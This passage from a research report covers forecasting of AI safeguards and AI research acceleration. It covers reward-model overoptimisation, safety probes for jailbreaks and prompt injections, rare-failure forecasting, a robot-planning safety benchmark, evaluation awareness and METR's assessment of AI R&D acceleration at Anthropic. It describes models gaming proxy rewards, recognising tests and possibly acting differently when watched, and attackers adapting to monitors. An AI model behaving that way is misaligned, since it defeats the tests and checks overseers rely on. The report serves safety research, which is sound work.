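where α sets the initial benefit and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. In the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Beyond that point the optimised model is worse than the original, although the proxy rates it higher.

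The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the team could predict the peak reward for different sizes. They also chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they later extended the experiment to 60,000.

Later work confirmed the rise and fall but left its exact shape less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d also fitted well.

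Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Once K passes about log M, only more data can help, and more optimisation may do harm. The three researchers tested how the peak reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak, though for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted about as well.

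Either curve flattens very quickly, so the benefit of more data is predictable but soon becomes tiny. Suppose a developer gets a certain improvement by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, which is 500 times as many. If the trend continued, a second improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons under the square-root curve, or 150 million under the plain logarithm.

Both studies also leave out errors by the people who label answers. Labelers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that copied their choices perfectly would copy those mistakes.

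### Probes that read a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text, to predict whether, for example, a request is harmful. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the running cost, and a company can afford to check every conversation. But the company has to train a new probe on labelled examples for each new model.

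Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, asked whether a developer could predict a probe's quality before training it. They used 20 base models, which have had no post-training, from five open families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Existing datasets were too easy or too small to show how probes improve, so they built six new ones, each with up to a million labels for training:

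- true and false statements;
- sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim;
- violations of a content policy;
- harmful requests;
- jailbreaks, which wrap a request in text meant to get past a model's refusals;
- prompt injections, which hide a request in a document or web page that the model reads.

Every example has a near-twin that differs only in the words that decide the label. A request for a printer that turns out passable twenty-pound notes, for instance, sits beside the same request about stage money. The probe's error E is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen pair of examples, one harmful and one harmless, the wrong way round. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. (Researchers usually report 1 − E, under the name AUROC.)

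The error followed two laws:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D · √N)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. The first law gives the minimum error a probe reaches when labels are plentiful. The second describes how the error falls from chance level towards that minimum as labels are added, which takes fewer labels in larger models.

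For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and the true-or-false dataset, the fitted constants are A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. With 10,000 labels, a 7-billion-parameter model has a predicted error of 0.144. Using 100,000 labels would lower the error to 0.103, close to that model's floor of 0.098. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach 0.076 with 10,000 labels.

Probes therefore get better as models grow, even if the probing method stays the same. The improvement is slow, since halving the floor in this example takes a model about 23 times as large. The rate also varies between model families. Doubling the size cuts the error by 24 per cent in Qwen3.5 but by only 7 per cent in Ministral-3, so a developer can't rely on a rate measured on someone else's models.

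To test the laws as forecasts, Wu and Wei fitted them to the three or more smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the actual error in 72 per cent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 per cent. A straight line through the two largest of the fitted models came within 0.02 in 54 per cent. Wu and Wei also used the laws to choose between more labels and a larger model in 45 cases where either could reach a target error. In 73 per cent of these cases, the laws gave the option that needed less computation.

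A forecast miss of 0.02 matters more when the error being forecast is small. On the true-or-false dataset, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had an error of 0.18 and the largest had 0.056, so for the largest model a miss of 0.02 is more than a third of the error. The error measure also averages over every possible alarm threshold, whereas a monitor on a public product must use one that flags very few innocent users. A team can therefore use this kind of forecast to decide how many labels to collect, but it is a much weaker guide to how many attacks will get past the monitor.

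### Forecasting rare failures

A safeguard that holds in a thousand tests may still fail once in a million requests, and popular models receive far more requests than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures from a small sample. A model's answers are partly random, so a query it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. The paper calls the chance of this the query's elicitation probability, p. Researchers can measure p for each query and extrapolate from those values even when every test ends in a refusal, much as OpenAI used pass rates to forecast coding ability.

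Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. To estimate that factor, the researchers convert each p to the score −log(−log p) and fit a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest, which represents the worst of a typical hundred queries, produces a harmful answer once in a million (10^6) tries. The riskiest does so once in 10,000 (10^4) tries. The exponent therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000, and the method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

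| Number of queries | Exponent (−log₁₀ p) | Chance that the riskiest query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The developer would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer when running the test once. But if users send 100,000 such queries, once each, adding up the risks along the same curve gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer.

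Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest query, 72 per cent came that close across a wider range of settings, the longest of which extrapolated from 100 queries to 90,000. Their method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they would lead a company to release a model too confidently.

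For most of these tests, the team measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer that contained the key information, then forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts were right in 75 per cent of cases.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. An attacker who studies the model and changes tactics breaks that assumption, and the experiments did not include such an attacker. The method also extrapolates to more use of the same model, not to the next model, so a developer must repeat the measurements after each training run. It is therefore useful mainly between training and release, and after release, when updated forecasts could show how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

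### When ability grows faster than safety

None of these results shows whether safety keeps pace with ability, because their measures of safety can't be compared with any measure of ability. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same tasks in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. In their benchmark, DESPITE, a language model plans a robot's actions. One task is to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot could achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table, but the safe plan is to put it in a drawer and close the drawer. The model has to infer the danger from the description, and a program then checks the plan against formal rules.

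The size comparison covers 18 open models of 3 to 671 billion parameters on 1,044 hard tasks. With each tenfold increase in size, the share of tasks for which a model produced a workable plan rose by 26.8 percentage points. The share for which the plan was both workable and safe rose by 12.0 points, 0.45 times as fast (95 per cent interval 0.34 to 0.55). The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they would have worked, rose by only 4.5 points.

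The rate of safe completion was almost exactly planning ability multiplied by danger avoidance. Larger models completed more tasks safely mostly because more of their plans worked. Between the 3-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama models, the share of tasks with workable plans rose from 0.5 to 52.5 per cent, while danger avoidance rose from 41.4 to 52.0 per cent.

The two main slopes can be drawn as straight lines:

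Completed = 20 + 26.8 · x

Completed safely = 8 + 12.0 · x

where x is the number of tenfold increases in size. The slopes are the measured ones, and the starting values of 20 and 8 per cent are only for illustration.

| Size compared with the start | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Completed dangerously | Safe share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 12% | 40% |
| 10 times | 46.8% | 20% | 26.8% | 43% |
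| 100 times | 73.6% | 32% | 41.6% | 43% |

A forecaster could predict the trends in ability and safe completion perfectly, and the share of tasks that end in a dangerous but workable plan would still more than triple. A developer could show progress by reporting either the number of safe completions, which quadruples, or the share of workable plans that are safe, which rises slightly. A tenfold increase in model size raises ability by 26.8 points, but safe completion would need an increase of about 170 times to gain as much.

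The lines can't diverge forever, because no model can complete more than 100 per cent of tasks. But nearing that limit hasn't made models safe. Of the 23 models the team tested, the best planner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of tasks, but its plans were dangerous on more than 28 per cent. On harder tasks, a new pair of lines would also start from a lower point.

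A safeguard can improve quickly and still let more harmful requests through if the number of those requests grows enough. On the Qwen2.5 slope, a model ten times as large has a probe error about 40 per cent lower. If the share of harmful requests that the probe misses fell by the same proportion while the number of such requests doubled, about 20 per cent more would get through than before.

If such a forecast shows that scaling alone will leave the robot making too many dangerous plans, a company can start on a separate safeguard, such as a program that checks plans before the robot acts, months or years before the larger model is ready.

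### Whether tests stay informative

All these measurements depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. A model may behave differently if it can recognise the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If this ability grew with model size, the same test would become less trustworthy with each generation.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a power-law trend across 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Probes of the models' activations could tell whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use, and they did so better in larger models. If this trend holds, evaluators could forecast evaluation awareness in future models. But the study excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. The stated reason was signs that they had seen some benchmarks in training.

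*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) covered more sizes within each family and found no scaling law common to them. In Qwen2.5, the signal strengthened up to 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In Google's Gemma 2, it weakened steadily. The AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The earlier study had only one or two sizes for most families, so its overall trend could have hidden such differences.

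A signal in the activations also doesn't show that a model will act on it. Manek found the strongest signal in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which did no better than chance when asked directly whether a prompt was a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

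*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that developers report on evaluation awareness using different metrics, which makes it hard to follow a trend from one model to the next. Nobody can yet forecast how far to trust a given test on a future model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models scale. This warning is an informed judgment rather than a measured trend, but it gives evaluators a reason to use more than one kind of test.

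### From small open models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open models, because outside researchers need to know a model's size and often need to read its activations. Companies with the most capable models, known as frontier models, seldom disclose their size or give outsiders access to their activations. Whether the results carry over to frontier models depends on the method.

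The evidence for predictable improvement is strongest for probes. Wu and Wei fitted their laws to base models, whereas companies monitor post-trained models. When Wu and Wei repeated the true-or-false test on the post-trained versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, using a simpler probe, the error again fell as a power law, slightly faster than before (an exponent of 0.30 instead of 0.27), and it was lower at every size. It is less clear how to apply the laws to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include many frontier models. These behaved like ordinary models of a size somewhere between the number of parameters in use and the total. A frontier company can avoid much of the difficulty by fitting the laws to its own smaller models, but outsiders can't do this.

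The slopes from DESPITE carry over less well to some proprietary models. Three proprietary reasoning models, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, avoided danger in 71 to 81 per cent of their plans, compared with 38 to 57 per cent for the open models. Extending the open models' line would have underestimated them. Reasoning alone does not explain the difference, since open reasoning models stayed below 57 per cent. Proprietary training alone does not explain it either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 50 and 55 per cent. Something in how the companies trained those three models apparently mattered more than size, but Zhang and colleagues could not identify it from outside the companies. Three models are also too few to settle the question.

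Changing the training method can therefore raise safety above its trend, and could presumably lower it too. A safety forecast is most reliable when the next model comes from the same family and the developer trains it the same way.

Safeguard performance is harder to forecast when a model or an attacker deliberately works against the safeguard. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their laws might break down once models could. Developers can't predict when that will happen from a series of small models that all lack the ability. Attackers who adapt to a probe or filter are hard to forecast for a similar reason, because the published forecasts cover only a fixed set of attacks. A developer can still measure ability and safeguard performance on the same series of models, and decide in advance how wide a gap between them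 would make it add protection or delay a release. To account for opponents who adapt, the developer also has to keep attacking its own safeguards on each new model.

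## How AI-assisted research shortens the warning time

Forecasters who extend a trend line from past models assume that progress will continue at the same pace. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up research, better models will arrive sooner and help with later research, so the growth rate itself may rise. Forecasts based on past growth would then give dates that are too late, with the largest errors for the most distant capabilities.

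AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which using AI speeds up the development of better AI. At a factor of 2, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would in two without AI. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which AI agents automate AI research and progress that would take many years at the current rate takes only months.

### What a rising growth rate does to lead time

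Suppose a capability threshold lies 15 points above today's best model on an index like the ECI, and the top score has been rising by 15 points a year. A forecaster who extends the trend expects a model to reach the threshold in a year. If AI-assisted research doubles the rate to 30 points a year, a model will reach it in six months. A safeguard that takes nine months to build would then be ready three months after the threshold is reached, instead of three months before.

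The new rate may not stay constant either. Every gain makes the models better research assistants, which speeds up the next one. But later gains may also take longer, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The table shows how many months it takes to gain 15, 30 and 60 points, depending on which effect is stronger.

| Course of progress | 15 points | 30 points | 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
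| 15 points a year throughout | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 30 points a year throughout | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| First 15 points in 6 months, each further 15 take 20% less time | 6 | 10.8 | 17.7 |
| First 15 points in 6 months, each further 15 take 40% less time | 6 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| First 15 points in 6 months, each further 15 take 20% more time | 6 | 13.2 | 32.2 |

The lead time for the nearest threshold depends only on the initial doubling. For a threshold 60 points away, it could be anywhere from 13 to 32 months, even if everyone agrees that the rate has doubled. The safeguards that take longest to build depend on these distant dates. The acceleration in the accelerating rows can't continue forever. If each step kept taking 20 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many steps would fit into 30 months, since 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30. Something would stop the process first, perhaps a shortage of chips for experiments.

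Forecasters will also notice the change late. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the rate of progress doubles, the best model will be only 3.75 points ahead of the old trend after three months, which is within that margin of error. After six months the difference will be 7.5 points and much easier to see, but by then a model will have reached a threshold that was 15 points away. Even a forecaster who updates the trend will be slow to catch up. If they fit a line to one year at the old rate and one year at the new rate, they will get 22.5 points a year and predict that the next 15 points will take eight months instead of six.

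### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders can't measure AI R&D acceleration well from public models, because a company's strongest models and most of its research records are internal. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to both. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of how much computation the company's AI agents used. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

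METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project share this conclusion. METR had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute.

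Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Estimate | Rate compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

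METR's factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one, at the earlier rate. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it adds newer internal models. Much of the evidence for METR's figure comes from models that outsiders have never tested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them, whose training runs ended between July and October. Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one can still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate.

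The 1.4 figure is harder to interpret. Including models from other developers should make the estimate less dependent on one company's scores, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats the lower figure as an important limitation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparing their scores misleading. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

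METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but stresses that this is very uncertain. In late 2025, other causes probably played a large part. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, measured in logarithms, the AI R&D acceleration is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

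In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported a far larger effect. On average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. The two figures are closer than they look. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

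The amount of code Anthropic's engineers produce is misleading in a similar way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that much more code need not mean much faster research, though some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose coding takes half of an engineer's time, and each research result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double the number of results and the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that much of the extra code is code nobody would have bothered to write before.

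METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop the acceleration over the next twelve months, such as limits on data, compute for experiments or new algorithmic ideas, and saw no evidence of a significant one. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this finding. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists people at present, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

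METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment far more than they should for a question this important.

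### The dispute over the early warning threshold

Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that automates or greatly accelerates research, and whether the company had crossed it depended on whether AI had sped up its research by a factor of about 2. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its Risk Report that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, which METR was able to read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative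 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that the company seemed to have crossed it, based on her own reading of the main assessment and Anthropic's policy.

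METR's numbers better support saying that Anthropic plausibly crossed the line than saying that it did. Anthropic's August statement was about the effect of AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, that effect is a factor of 1.7, but if the overall factor is 3, the same calculation gives 2.4. With a range that wide, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2, so the evidence could not support a firm statement that the company was below the line. An estimate just under 2 would also have failed the test in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required the company to show that a model was well below a threshold.

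A threshold defined by a rate of progress also gives a late warning. A company can test in a day whether a model can help make a weapon, but measuring a rate takes several months, and progress continues at the new pace in the meantime. Anthropic's earlier monitoring wasn't much help either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The report's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The report also relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim, mainly because of later evidence about what the model could do.

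Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that Anthropic had made them because the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

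His argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify showing them to only one outside group. A second auditor or a government body could examine the same evidence in confidence. Zvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

### How forecasters revised their dates

The AI Futures Project had already shortened its forecasts in April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason for the change was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an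 automated coder would need from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that reduction alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

In August the group's dates moved only slightly, but its method changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to start from the speed-up that AI already gives software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend that trend. A rise in the speed-up from 1.5 to 2 counts as a full doubling, because the remainder goes from 0.5 to 1. The method avoids the question of what time horizon an automated coder needs, but a small error in today's speed-up can move the forecast a good deal, especially while the speed-up is close to 1.

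Five days after METR's assessment, the forecasters published a much larger revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest in the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of it arriving before 2029.

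The forecasters called the acceleration "very unexpected". They calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Measured time horizons, however, had lagged behind the scenario's curve throughout 2025 and into 2026, so AI was helping research more than the forecasters had expected for its measured ability. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

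A revision of about three years is large for one study of one company. It is defensible if METR's central estimate is right, because a research speed-up compounds. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80 per cent of that, the AI R&D acceleration would be only 1.23, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and the case for moving the dates so far would mostly disappear.

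Other forecasters differed over how much to revise. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on how much research Claude leads. He concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. This only weakly confirms METR's finding, because both rely on data from Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worried that people were starting to treat a real possibility as the expected outcome. He also thought many of the revisions were overdue, since the companies had been describing the speed-up for months.

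Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine describes such an early date as an outlier even among people who worry about these risks. Well-informed people who read the same report gave odds for 2027 both above and below 50 percent, so a plan that needs several more years of warning would carry a large risk.

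### Reasons to doubt a runaway acceleration

METR lists reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. AECI consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI may be improving faster on these than on the rest of research. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look high. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effect in the real world.

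Figures on real work would help with the first problem. Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has not released data on its own use of AI that is as good or as detailed as OpenAI's. If agents at Anthropic, like those at OpenAI, have barely become more reliable on short tasks, people would still have to find and correct many errors, which would limit how much AI could speed up research without human help.

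Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90 per cent faster around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR found an increase of almost exactly the same size at Anthropic. A new training method can therefore nearly double the rate of progress, so the size of the speed-up at Anthropic does not by itself show that AI was the cause. Most of METR's evidence about the cause is in the parts that Anthropic redacted.

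People who work with AI every day are also poor judges of how much it helps them. In early 2026, before METR's visit, Anthropic appeared to endorse a claim that Claude Mythos made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that this could mean AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. The post calls that very unlikely and says that, if it were true, transformative AI should be expected much sooner. METR's estimate of how much AI sped up the company's overall progress, about two times, is also well below four. But the two figures measure different things, since research needs compute as well as labour, and faster staff still have to wait for experiments to finish.

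METR's independence is also limited because it depends on the companies' cooperation for access. Mother Jones notes that, for this reason, critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic. METR did publish conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including that the company might have crossed its own threshold. This is some evidence that the need for access did not soften METR's judgment, but readers can't check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Cotra herself called for far more and better concrete evidence.

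In September, two months before METR's assessment came out, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. This is compatible with METR's finding. A loop sustains itself if each better model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, so that each step takes less time than the last without more staff or compute. AI can double the pace of research without meeting this condition. Progress then jumps to a faster rate, but each further step takes longer unless the company keeps adding people and chips, as in the last row of the table above. Even in that case, the lead time for the nearest threshold is halved, so planners who doubt that a runaway loop will occur still have only half the time to finish the next safeguard.

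### Telling a lasting acceleration from a temporary one

The next few models will provide the simplest evidence of whether the faster pace will last. If Anthropic gained from a single improvement, such as a better training method, its index should return to the old slope from a higher starting point. If AI has permanently sped up research, the slope should stay steep, and it should get steeper if the feedback is strong. In the example with 15 points a year, the steep and old slopes differ by 7.5 points after six months, so several new models should be enough to tell them apart. Distinguishing a constant fast rate from a rising one would take longer, because the two differ little at first. If each 15-point step took 20 per cent less time than the last, the second step would take 4.8 months instead of 6.

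*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow as developers run out of room to expand reinforcement learning. If growth slowed while companies were using more AI than ever in their research, that would suggest that reinforcement learning, rather than the help from AI, had produced most of the earlier speed-up.

OpenAI and Google also use advanced models in their research, so if AI is the main cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, their progress should speed up too, perhaps a few months later. So far the public figures show nothing close to a doubling. OpenAI's internal index has risen only about a sixth faster than Epoch's index of public models. OpenAI may get less help from AI, or something specific to Anthropic may explain much of its speed-up.

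Industry-wide growth rates can rise without any company speeding up. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI three- to four-fold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Similarly, the slope of an index of the best models can rise once, when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead, and then stay at the new level.

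The most direct test would vary how much researchers use AI and measure the effect on their results. METR has had difficulty running even a simple version of this. Its first trial, with experienced software developers in early 2025, found that AI made them about 20 per cent slower. It began a second trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

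An AI company could avoid the refusals by randomly assigning some teams an older model instead of none. If a newer model speeds up research, the teams that have it should reach the same improvement in training efficiency with less staff time. The company would also need to record how much compute each team used for experiments. If newer models save staff time but not experimental compute, chips will become the bottleneck and the acceleration will level off. If they also reduce the number of experiments needed, the acceleration could continue much longer.

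Planners can't wait for all of this evidence. If a safeguard takes eighteen months to build, six more months of measurements would use up a third of that time. It is therefore safer to assume the faster rate will last and start building. If the rate returns to normal, the safeguard will be finished early, but a team that waits and finds the rate still high can't recover the six months.

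## Why foreseen capabilities still find institutions unprepared

A company that accepts a forecast can start building a safeguard the same week, but a government first has to pass a law, find money and staff, write technical rules and give companies time to comply. Together these steps usually take years, and most of them were slow long before anyone tried to regulate AI.

### How long each step takes

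Officials can respond to a trend only after they notice it, and AI progress has become harder for them to see. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that the best model's time horizon, on METR's measure, grew about fourfold, from 41 minutes at the end of 2024 to 2 hours 53 minutes at the end of 2025. Yet much of that year's public debate was about whether progress was slowing down. The gains were most noticeable in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never use. OpenAI also found that improvements mattered little to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already answered that user's questions well enough.

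The European Union took about three years to agree on the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. National governments settled on a common position in December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. Parliament held its final vote in March 2024, and the Council approved the act on 21 May, 37 months after the proposal, according to the official record, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*. One benefit of the long procedure was that Parliament and the Council added a chapter, absent from the original proposal, on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025, *AI Act implementation timeline*).

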